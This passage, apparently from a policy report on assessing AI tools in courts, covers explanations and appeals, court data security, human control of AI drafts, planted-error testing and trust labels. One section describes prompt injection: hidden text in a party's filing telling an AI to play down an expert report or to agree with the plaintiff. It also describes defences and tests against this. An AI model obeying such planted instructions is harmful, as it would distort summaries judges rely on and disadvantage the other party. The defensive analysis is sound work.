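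Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. These are large effects for a few sentences, though people who got an explanation were still slightly inclined to appeal on average.

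The two kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by almost the same amount, although only one dealt with the person's own case. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from receiving any explanation at all, and less from its content. If so, a false explanation in the same polite tone might work nearly as well.

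The participants had no money or liberty at stake, and the survey measured intentions to appeal rather than actual appeals. Evidence from real cases is lacking. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research, found no study of how AI affected individuals when a UK justice body or service used it to triage, advise on or decide their matter. The Dublin results do fit earlier experiments in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. People in those experiments saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, but a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap.

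A court with a backlog may be too quick to treat fewer appeals as a success. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal if they got no explanation.

| | Appeals against 900 sound rulings | Appeals against 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 360 | 40 | 400 |
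| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 270 | 80 | 350 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the total, so it is impossible to tell from the total which kind a court is using. The reassuring kind leaves ten more wrong rulings unchallenged. The informative kind brings thirty more wrong rulings before an appeal court, and it still saves more work than the reassuring kind.

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake that a careful reader of the explanation could find, then compare their intentions to appeal. Asking readers to rate the explanations is not a substitute for this test. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports an experiment on predictive policing in which participants rated visual and hybrid explanations as more useful than none, and those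 who found the explanations useful tended to trust the system more.

Courts can also write explanations that are more likely to be informative. For a costs order, the court could list the invoices the tool counted, the errors the tool is known to make in such cases, and the changes the judge made to the draft. It should put the appeal deadline on the same page.

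## Security and confidentiality of court data

The records that let an appeal court reconstruct what a drafting tool did may include a sealed witness statement, the judge's questions about it and every discarded draft. A court that keeps these records for transparency must also protect them.

Security specialists divide data security into three parts. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, and a court loses it when a newspaper obtains a sealed file that names an informant. Integrity means that nobody can change the data without permission. It fails if someone alters "I saw him" to "I never saw him" in a transcript. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A system that crashes on the morning of a hearing is not available, even if it has never leaked data.

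### The breach of the US federal courts

Lawyers file American federal cases through a system called CM/ECF. According to U.S. Courts' *Judges Outline Accelerated Modernization of Case Management System* (2026), it is nearly thirty years old and gives the public access to more than a billion records. Most filings are public, but judges seal some, for instance to protect people who give information to the police.

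Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (August 2025) reported that intruders had had access to the US courts' system for several years and had searched specifically for sealed records. They got in with stolen login details and through a flaw in an outdated server. Bloomberg's sources said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The courts did not announce until May 2025 that they had begun to introduce multifactor authentication, which makes a stolen password much less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

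The repairs protected confidentiality but made records less available. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that more than 20 courts stopped anyone from viewing sealed documents electronically. Some courts went back to paper for sensitive cases, and Court Watch notes that it is unclear how those filings will ever become public. The judiciary now expects to finish a replacement for CM/ECF two to three years earlier than planned.

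None of the reported methods involved AI. But an AI assistant connected to a filing system would make a stolen password more useful to an intruder, who could ask for a summary of every sealed statement instead of searching for them one at a time. The assistant should therefore be able to open only what its user may open, and preferably only the case the user is working on. CEPEJ suggests that courts adopt "zero trust", which means verifying every user and device before giving access to case files, even inside the court's own network.

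### What an ordinary security certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to identify its security risks, choose measures against them and keep checking that the measures work. Quiniou, who included this certificate among his indicators, counted about a hundred such measures. He was comfortable relying on a standard written mainly by companies in the sector, because those companies want strong security themselves.

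The certificate concerns how an organisation manages security, and the organisation defines the scope. A supplier could certify its data centre but not the team that builds the drafting tool. A court should therefore ask for the scope and for the "statement of applicability", which lists the measures the supplier has adopted and gives reasons for omitting the others.

| Event | What ISO/IEC 27001 addresses | What it can miss in an AI tool |
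|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a clerk's password | Access rights and login checks | The assistant may search files that the clerk could not open |
| A supplier receives court data | Choice and supervision of suppliers | The supplier may pass each query on to the owner of the base model |
| A court deletes a file | Storage and deletion | Copies may survive in saved conversations or in a trained model |
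| A party files a harmful document | Protection against malicious software | Ordinary words can misdirect a language model |
| A service fails | Backups and emergency plans | The owner of an outside model may withdraw it |

The EU AI Act also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but only for high-risk tools. A tool that transcribes closed hearings is probably outside that category, although it processes some of a court's most confidential material.

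Keeping court data and training on it are separate risks, and a provider can promise to avoid one without mentioning the other. A provider that never trains on court data may still keep it for some weeks to investigate misuse, and a thief could reach it during that time. Training has longer-lasting effects, because deleting a document does not remove what a model has learned from it. An assessor can test a promise not to train by putting an invented case with unusual details through the tool and asking the provider's later models about it. If a model reproduces the details, the provider has broken its promise, but a failure to reproduce them proves little because models do not repeat everything they have learned.

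A certificate for an approved AI tool does not cover other chatbots that court staff use without approval. CEPEJ calls this unapproved use "shadow AI". It warns in its guidelines that staff who use unofficial services, free or paid, may unintentionally send data to American data centres, and that the companies running those services may then use the data for training. Whether they do depends on the terms of service, which busy staff are unlikely to read.

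A ban on public chatbots is hard to enforce. Network records show visits from court computers but not from a clerk's own phone, so an assessor should also survey staff anonymously. The more promising remedy is to give staff a tool good enough that they don't need public chatbots. In the foreword to the *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), published by DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, a minister writes that the state supplies its officials with French and European tools.

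### A judge asks for a summary

Suppose a judge in a dispute over building defects asks an AI assistant to summarise a 400-page file. The contractor wrote 60 of those pages, and they contain an instruction, invisible on screen, for any AI reading the file to play down the expert's report.

The model receives the supplier's standing instructions, the judge's request and the file as one long text. Developers train models to follow the instructions and the request and to treat the file as material, but this training does not always work. Schlegel points out in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that an assistant reads a document's full text layer, including any text the judge does not see. An instruction hidden there could lead the model to summarize the expert's report in one line instead of a page. A citation check would not catch this, because the summary would contain no false statement.

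In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed motions in Connecticut containing hidden text instructing any AI to agree with him. Bush and Gray (2026) describe the decision of 6 August 2026 as apparently the first to sanction such an attempt against an American court. The judge found the text because he was reading on paper and noticed odd white space. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) records that the court does not use AI to read motions, so the case is evidence that parties will try this, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed.

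The judge compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side speaks to the court without the other's knowledge. As the law firm Holland & Hart explains, opposing counsel cannot see or answer the hidden text. The comparison is apt and suggests a safeguard in which both parties could receive the summary and point out what it leaves out.

A program can also compare a document's text layer with the visible page and flag any difference, although it will flag badly scanned letters too. This check would not catch a visible instruction on page 43 of an annex, which a busy judge may never reach. It is therefore safer to limit what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises does not need to send messages, open other cases or search the web. Without those abilities, it may still give the judge a bad summary if it follows an undetected instruction, but it cannot send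 the file to anyone.

The usual statistics are less reassuring for security than for accuracy, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. A tool that ignores planted instructions in 299 files has done well against instructions of that kind, but an attacker will keep looking for a kind that works. The assessor should have paid testers invent new ones, and repeat the exercise whenever the model changes.

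### What to test and what to log

| Test | Result to look for | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a sealed case from an account without access | A refusal that does not confirm that the case exists | The user, the device, the time and the refusal |
| Plant instructions in a party's document | The same main points as in the summary of the clean file | The documents read, any warning, and any action the tool attempted |
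| Send invented personal details through the tool | No details reach an outside provider without permission | The exact text that left the court, its destination and the model version |
| Delete a conversation | It disappears from the court's and the provider's systems by the agreed date | The time of deletion and the provider's confirmation |
| Alter one word in a stored transcript | The system detects the change | Who changed what, with the earlier version |
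| Disconnect the outside model during a mock hearing | Staff can carry on by another method | The length of the interruption and any lost work |

A complete log contains confidential information from the case files, so it needs at least the same protection as the files themselves. It also reveals what a judge was considering before the judgment. Technicians at the ministry may need to know when a query failed, but they do not need to read the query itself. The system should store the content of queries separately from the technical data, let very few people open it, and record each time someone does.

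### Chat-TF, a design that an assessor can test

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court introduced Chat-TF in 2025 as an internal alternative to commercial chatbots. According to Brunner (2026), in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*, Chat-TF replaces identifying details in a query and restores them in the answer only when the query goes to a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. It skips this step with the open models Llama 3.3 and Apertus. Slides from the court show that the interface marks a chat green if the data stay in the court and grey if they leave it. Users get access only after training.

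An assessor can test this design without seeing inside the commercial model, because it has a clear border that every outgoing query crosses. The assessor could write 500 invented queries containing known names, addresses and case numbers, capture what crosses the border, and count the queries in which at least one detail remains. (Brunner's figure of 92% of details found is for anonymising judgments and does not show how Chat-TF would do.)

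Three other faults are worth looking for. The system may restore the wrong name, so that a summary attributes an assault to its victim, which is a failure of integrity. If the anonymising software crashes, the system should block the query at the border instead of sending it unanonymised. Users may also mistake a grey chat for a green one, which the assessor can test by giving clerks a sensitive file and watching which model they choose.

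The court also asks users to mark correct answers so that it can later adapt the AI to its needs. This is sensible, but if the training data include users' queries, a detail from one judge's confidential case could appear in another judge's answer. The same questions apply to the court's reuse of data as to a supplier's.

An outside body can examine such a tool. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announces an audit of whether Chat-TF and the court's anonymisation software save work and whether their use meets principles of trustworthiness.

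### What anonymisation leaves exposed

A query about "the mayor of a village of 400 people, who owns its only sawmill" contains no name, but anyone in the district could identify the person.

Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports that University of Zurich researchers collected 122,218 Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2018 and found that algorithms could undo the anonymity of rulings by combining large amounts of data. Language models may make this easier. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found that the models of the time often identified people from anonymised Wikipedia pages but struggled with real Swiss rulings. Model size and text length were among the factors that most affected performance. Models have since become far more capable and can read much longer texts, so the poor results on rulings are now weak evidence that anonymised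 rulings are safe.

Court data can be confidential even when it contains no names. In a dispute over a manufacturing process, the description of the process is the secret, and a summary that omits it is useless. The provider also learns from the account that a query came from the Supreme Court and when it was sent. An investor could learn a good deal from a series of questions about one merger.

Because the court keeps the key for restoring the names, the technique counts as pseudonymisation under European law, and the data remain personal data in the court's hands. Chat-TF's approach makes sense for a routine question about an ordinary case. If a file is sealed, or its facts identify the people in it, the court should use a model hosted inside the court or no model at all.

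### Hosting at home

The French justice ministry's *Intelligence artificielle au service de la Justice* (2026) requires AI tools to run on French or European infrastructure to protect sensitive data, the secrecy of criminal investigations and business secrets. The argument is that a provider must obey the courts and government of its own country, which may order it to hand over data or stop serving a customer. A contract with a French court cannot override such an order, so the court should choose a provider that answers to French or European law.

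The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a server's location alone does not determine who can obtain the data on it. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the right legal order can demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction wherever the data are stored, including in an American company's data centre outside Paris. In the foreword to the guide for officials, the minister uses a better test, which is whether the state controls the servers. Encryption does not remove the problem either, because even if a court keeps the key to its stored files, an ordinary language model has to receive readable text to summarise it.

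Control over data concerns who may lawfully read it, copy it or cut off access to it, while technical security concerns how hard it is for someone without that right to do the same. The US federal courts ran their own filing system under US law, but intruders still read sealed files for years. A federal judge told Congress that underinvestment had left the judiciary's systems "outdated and vulnerable", according to Bloomberg. A small court that moves its files from a well-run foreign cloud to its own old server may gain more control over them but make them less secure.

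CEPEJ recommends that public authorities have exclusive control of the infrastructure when courts run open models on public servers, but accepts collaboration with suppliers for commercial models. Even under full public control, it matters which authority is in charge. If the ministry runs the servers, the executive holds the questions that judges ask about cases in which it is a party. A certificate should state who owns the infrastructure, which jurisdiction's law applies to the owner and who holds the keys, and report the results of the security tests separately.

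The cost of hosting AI on a court's own hardware depends on the task. For data protection reasons, the Swiss court bought two specialised processor cards to train its anonymisation model instead of renting computing power from companies such as Google or Amazon. A large language model for thousands of judges would need far more hardware.

### When the encryption ages

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, but cryptography can change faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used method for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use, but a later one might.

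Courts keep some secrets for decades, so a thief can copy an encrypted file now and wait for a way to read it. Many courts also sign judgments electronically, and a broken signature method could let someone forge one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that signatories of an open letter on AI and cyber defence expected AI attacks to become more numerous and more complicated within months.

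A criterion that names a particular algorithm could be out of date before the certificate expires. A better criterion would require the methods that the national cybersecurity agency currently recommends for data with the lifespan of court files, a list of every place where the tool uses cryptography, and the replacement of any method within, say, 90 days if the agency withdraws its recommendation. The assessor should also be able to reopen the certificate before the yearly check. A new method cannot protect files that someone has already copied, so the court should send out and store as little as the task allows.

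## Human control: whether the judge still decides

If judges sign whatever the software drafts, the software is deciding the court's cases, even if the court's files are secure. Nearly every charter for court AI promises human control, but that term can mean three things.

A judge has formal control if no order takes effect without the judge's approval. Practical control also requires the time, information and power to disagree. Effective control means the judge catches the tool's errors.

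Suppose a judge receives 40 AI-drafted cost orders on a Friday afternoon. Nothing goes out without her signature, so she has formal control. But she has only four hours, which is six minutes per draft, and checking one set of invoices takes twenty minutes. She therefore has little practical control. If the court gives her a week instead, she has practical control but may still miss errors, because the last 200 drafts were fine and this one reads well. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

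An assessor can confirm formal control in minutes by trying to issue an order without a judge's login. To check practical control, the assessor has to look at workloads, screens and court rules. The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight mostly concern practical control. Measuring effective control requires knowing which drafts are wrong.

### What two judiciaries promise

In its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026), adopted in January, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) promises that its judges and advocates general, who advise it on cases, will "remain in full control" of judicial procedures. It lists automation bias among the main risks and warns that over-reliance on AI could freeze the development of case law and favour some legal cultures over others, as well as cause individual mistakes.

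The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales followed on 9 October with its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's central rule that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement also bars AI from deciding outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

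| Promise | Made by | What an assessor can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge approves every AI output | England and Wales | The record of approvals | Whether the judge read it |
| Users check accuracy and completeness in each case | CJEU | How long a draft was open, which sources the user opened | Whether the check found the errors |
| Users report errors and even doubts | CJEU | The number of reports | Errors that nobody noticed |
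| Someone is responsible for each final document | CJEU | The name on the record | Whether that person could check it |
| Judges use only approved tools, with web access disabled | England and Wales | The software and settings on court computers | Use on private phones |
| AI does not displace judicial reasoning | England and Wales | Requests that ask the tool to decide | What persuaded the judge |

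An assessor can observe mostly formal or practical control here. Error reports look like evidence of effective control, but a month without reports could mean either that the tool made no mistakes or that nobody checked for them.

The CJEU also promises regular tests and audits, but only of tools that its own services or contractors develop. For ready-made products, it promises reasonable steps based on the available information, which may be limited to what the supplier chooses to provide.

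The English judiciary has piloted AI on tasks such as summaries, chronologies and redaction, partly to find out how much human checking the output needs. This matters because judges cannot keep the promise to verify every output if checking an AI chronology properly takes 40 minutes and the timetable allows ten.

### Risk scores in Wisconsin and Virginia

The best evidence on how judges respond to a tool comes from pretrial risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signature or must first deposit money. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

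*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but the commissioner saw them in only half of the cases, chosen essentially at random (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

The scores changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But the trial found no significant effect on new crimes (28% with the scores, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

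*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases in more detail. Decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when it was hidden and 76% when it was visible. The share of people who had to deposit money was almost the same (25.2% and 25.6%), so the recommendation mostly changed which people had to deposit money rather than how many.

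It is hard to judge whether these decisions were correct, because nobody can observe what a person who had to pay would have done if released on a signature. But the two halves can still be compared, because the random split should give both about the same share of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature. If 12% of everyone in one half got a signature release and then committed a crime, compared with 10% in the other, the decisions in the first half included more mistaken releases. Similar reasoning works for people who had to pay unnecessarily.

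Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make decisions significantly more accurate. Commissioners rejected the recommendation they saw in about a quarter of cases, which is good evidence of practical control, but they did not necessarily reject it in the right cases. Following it every time would have been worse, mainly because more people would have had to pay unnecessarily. The power to disagree was therefore worth having, but an assessor could not have learned this from the override rate, because a judge who corrects the tool's mistakes and one who adds new mistakes can both disagree with it 25% of the time.

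Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons why outcomes did not change. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail itself seems to have influenced only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a commissioner who caught every error in the scores could hardly have reduced crime, so we can learn little from the outcomes about whether control was effective.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame. A statistician might count that leniency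 as a failure to follow the evidence, while a judge might call it a correct application of the law, so people have to agree on what an error is before they can measure whether judges catch errors.

The two studies agree that judges respond to scores without obeying them and that reoffending does not clearly fall. They differ on how much the scores changed decisions, and there are several possible reasons:

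- Dane County commissioners saw the scores in every second case or so, and may have applied what they learned to the other cases, which would shrink the measured effect.
- Virginia's study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in sentencing could have affected its results.
- Individual judges matter. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can change the measured effect of a score.
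- The decisions differed too. A commissioner chooses between two forms of release at a short hearing, while a sentencing judge chooses a number of months.

How much a judge relies on a score may also depend on the setting. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision online from written files, without a hearing. A judge who has only a police affidavit and a criminal record might rely on a score more than a commissioner who hears lawyers from both sides. If so, a certificate based on tests in live hearings would not be valid for decisions made without one.

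### A language model in Pakistan's trial courts

A language model can write a whole order, whereas a risk score is a single number. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment on judges using a language model. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and uses a model from the now outdated GPT-4 family. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and training in using it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

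Districts with more judges in the first trained class resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of these judges, about 20%, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

This does not necessarily contradict the null result in Wisconsin, because the two trials measured different things. Mehmood and colleagues mainly measured how many cases courts finished, and a tool can speed up work without making it more accurate. They used appeals as a check on quality, which is reasonable but weak, because their court records cover only one year after the training, higher courts may take several more years to reverse a bad ruling, and a litigant cannot appeal against an error that nobody notices. They also had a language model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about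 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group, and two Pakistani lawyers mostly agreed with its choices. That is decent evidence of better writing, but the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the judges caught.

The chat records are more informative about control. Nearly 60% of requests asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. These requests show that judges with full formal control sometimes ask software to do work that is supposed to remain theirs. They do not show that the assistant decided a fifth of the cases, because some judges may have discarded the answers.

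Workload probably contributes to this. The judges in the study decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing. That is about 37 minutes per case, and many cases must get much less.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure effective control is to give judges drafts with known errors and count how many they correct. The test could work as follows:

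1. A panel of experienced judges prepares realistic invented files and agrees on an acceptable order, or range of orders, for each.
2. The assessor has the tool draft the orders, corrects any mistakes, then plants errors in some of them. These should be of several kinds, such as a provision that does not exist, a real one that does not support the point, a missing argument, or a reversal of winner and loser.
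3. Judges review the drafts in the time they would normally have. Other judges, chosen at random, write orders for the same files without the tool.
4. The assessor counts the errors that the reviewers corrected, the errors they missed, and the correct drafts they made wrong.

People often forget to count the correct drafts that reviewers make wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft orders are wrong and reviewers fix 20 of them. The error rate seems to fall from 5% to 3%. But if the reviewers also introduce errors into 19 of the 950 correct drafts, 49 orders are wrong at the end, only one fewer than before the review.

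The problem gets worse as the tool improves. The second row below assumes a better tool, with reviewers who catch bad drafts and spoil good ones at the same rates as before.

| Wrong drafts before review | Caught | Missed | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong orders after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

In general, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers put right, and *w* the share of correct drafts that they spoil. Then:

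share of wrong orders = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *w* is smaller than *ec*/(1 − *e*). Reviewers can spoil up to 2.1% of correct drafts with the first tool before they add more errors than they remove, but only 0.4% with the better tool. Judges may trust a better tool more, so they would change fewer drafts and catch fewer errors. Nobody can predict the net effect, which is a good reason to repeat the test after a major update.

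Courts still have reasons to keep the review. Some errors are more serious than others, and catching 20 orders that name the wrong winner matters far more than avoiding 19 small mistakes in the sums, so the assessor should count each kind separately. Someone also has to answer for the order. But a court that relies on review to make a mediocre tool safe should know whether the review achieves that. The assessor can check by comparing the results with those of the judges who worked without the tool. If those judges get 35 orders in 1,000 wrong, the first tool has made the court less accurate even though a judge approved every order.

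The planted errors have to be rare. If half the drafts contain one, reviewers will become suspicious and check everything, which they would not normally do. At a rate of 5%, 40 judges could review 25 drafts each, a total of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors. If they caught 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 92 planted errors, and so more than 1,800 drafts.

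Judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result is likely to overstate how carefully they normally check. Airport security services reduce this problem by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags during normal shifts. With the judges' general consent, a court could likewise mix invented files into a month's work, as long as the system stops every order made in an invented case before it reaches anyone.

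### Training judges

In his certification plan, Quiniou listed several aids to user control: a helpline, a clear interface, user guides, a short tutorial for each function, and training. An assessor can easily confirm that these exist. More usefully, he suggested tests with "average" users to see whether the aids produce the desired result. He did not specify that result, but for a drafting tool the obvious one is that more users catch its errors.

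The Pakistani experiment shows that the content of training matters. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments on drafting and on checking answers against their sources. Judges who took it logged in to the assistant about 56 times on average, compared with 10 for those who got the assistant and the general course. The targeted group also made a larger share of requests for improving text and summarising, and asked fewer open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. Both groups had attended a course about technology, so a certificate that recorded only attendance would not have shown this difference.

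Heavier use of AI after training is not by itself a sign of success, because it creates more opportunities for error. A better indicator would be how many planted errors judges catch before the course and again six months later. If they caught 40% both times, the training has not improved effective control, even if they liked the lectures.

Some judges need this training more than others. Neilson's *‘Lack of uniformity’* (2026) reports an Australian Federal Court judge's view that judges and tribunal members differ in how well they understand what AI is, when to use it and what risks it brings. An average catch rate of 70% could therefore come from one group that catches nearly everything and another that catches very little. The training also goes out of date. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version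 only six months old.

### A litigant's right to refuse

CEPEJ's charter also gives litigants a right to refuse AI, which the CJEU's charter does not. Under Quiniou's plan, an assessor would check that a banner offers this choice and that a refusal takes effect.

These checks would show that people can refuse the tool, but not whether they can do so without pressure. Suppose cases with AI take three months and ordinary cases take fourteen. A tenant who needs a €1,500 deposit back to pay for the next flat will accept the tool whatever they think of it. Someone in custody before trial has even less choice, because refusing could mean eleven more months in a cell. A debtor, on the other hand, might refuse just to delay payment. A 99% acceptance rate under these conditions would not be evidence that people trust the tool.

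The gap would be hardest to avoid in courts that are already overloaded. According to Mehmood and colleagues, Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU.

A court can choose whether to put people who refuse the tool in a separate, slower queue. Suppose a judge can finish 100 cases a month with the tool and 80 without it. If everyone accepts, 1,000 cases take 10 months of a judge's time. If 10% refuse and keep their place in the same queue, the cases take 10.25 months. Everyone waits slightly longer, but refusing adds almost nothing to a person's own wait, so it gives a debtor no useful delay. If everyone refused, the work would take 12.5 months, but this would also suggest to the court that people don't trust its tool.

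The court should therefore publish the refusal rate and the median waiting time for both groups, and an assessor could set a limit on the difference in waiting times. Litigants may fear that a refusal will annoy the court, so the judge deciding the case should not be able to see who refused, except where the refusal affects the judge's own work. The banner also has to explain what the litigant can refuse. An "ordinary" judge may well use AI to search case law or transcribe the hearing, so someone who clicks "refuse" expecting a judge who uses no AI may be mistaken. Asking a few hundred users what they think they have agreed to would show whether they understand the banner.

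### Whether testing judges threatens their independence

Judges have good reasons to be wary of the planted-error test. A ministry could use the scores in promotion decisions, or define "errors" to include rulings it dislikes. If the scores became public, litigants might try to avoid particular judges. Quiniou worried about a similar problem with prediction tools, and proposed removing judges' names and court locations from the data so that parties could not shop for a favourable court.

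The choice of errors removes much of the danger. Citing a provision that does not exist is an error whatever a judge's philosophy, but a sentence at the lenient end of the legal range is a matter of discretion, which the test should leave out. The test therefore cannot show whether judges gradually move towards a tool's suggested figure. A randomised comparison could check for this without calling anyone wrong. Half the judges would see the tool's figure before choosing their own, and researchers would compare only the two groups' averages.

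In England and Wales, the natural choice to run the test is a judicial body, such as the steering group that oversees AI for the judiciary, perhaps with outside statisticians. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 what assessment the government had made of AI in the courts, a minister replied that the independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies (Ministry of Justice, *Courts*, 2025). A United Nations report quoted by Mehmood and colleagues also recommends that such studies take place "under judicial supervision". Judges seem willing to take part. About half of Pakistan's trial judges voluntarily enrolled in Mehmood and colleagues' own experiment, though the organisers offered certificates and, for the most engaged 1%, an invitation to a symposium in Zurich.

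Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, so a judiciary that wants an accurate figure should draw judges at random and make it easy to take part during working hours. Each judge could see their own result, and everyone else would see only the total. In a court with three judges, someone could still work out a judge's result from the total, so small courts should pool their results.

If the total is poor, the remedy need not involve the judges. The court could ask the supplier to show the source passage beside each statement, or give judges ten minutes per draft instead of six, and then run the test again.

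## Whether labels change what people trust and what public bodies buy

An assessor could measure how many errors judges miss and publish the result on a certificate, but this would achieve nothing if nobody acted on it. A trust label can affect four things, and most research covers only the first.

| Outcome | Example for a tool that drafts cost orders | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A litigant says she trusts orders drafted with the tool | A survey |
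| Reliance | A judge changes fewer of its drafts | Records of edits, planted errors |
| Uptake | The supplier applies for the label | Applicants as a share of eligible suppliers |
| Purchasing | A ministry chooses the tool over an unlabelled rival | Bid scores and signed contracts |

A label can succeed on one measure and fail on another. If judges check labelled drafts less carefully, they are relying on them more, but their orders may get worse. A very demanding label might impress ministries across Europe but attract no applicants.

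### Two early experiments that disagree

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample representative by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes one, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

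Trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones, so people still trusted a labelled AI with a diagnosis or a loan less than an unlabelled one with their music. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 5 in the low-stakes ones. No group gave both ratings without seeing a label. Participants could easily guess why the researchers were asking again, and some may have raised their answers to be helpful.

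*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, though trust did increase among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This suggests that the effect of a court label would depend heavily on its issuer. A mark from a judicial council might reassure people who trust judges but do little for those who think the courts are against them.

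One proposed explanation for such disagreements is that a label helps only when people already have doubts. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 191 people online and 306 in a field experiment. Certificates made a site seem more trustworthy only if it would have rated below a certain level without them. Above that level, they also did not make visitors more likely to register. The larger gain in Scharowski and colleagues' high-stakes scenarios fits this pattern, although people there also had more room to move up because they started at 49 rather than 67.

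If the explanation is right, a label would add little trust to a tool on a well-respected court's website, because visitors already trust the court. It would add more to an unknown start-up that offers to settle disputes with landlords. A careless label could also do the most harm there, since people would lose doubts that may have been justified.

### What people think a label means

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label's four categories. Eleven said "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. The main omission was information about the AI's performance. The label's "reliability" criteria cover matters such as keeping the service running, but one interviewee wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or 80%. Some interviewees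 worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.

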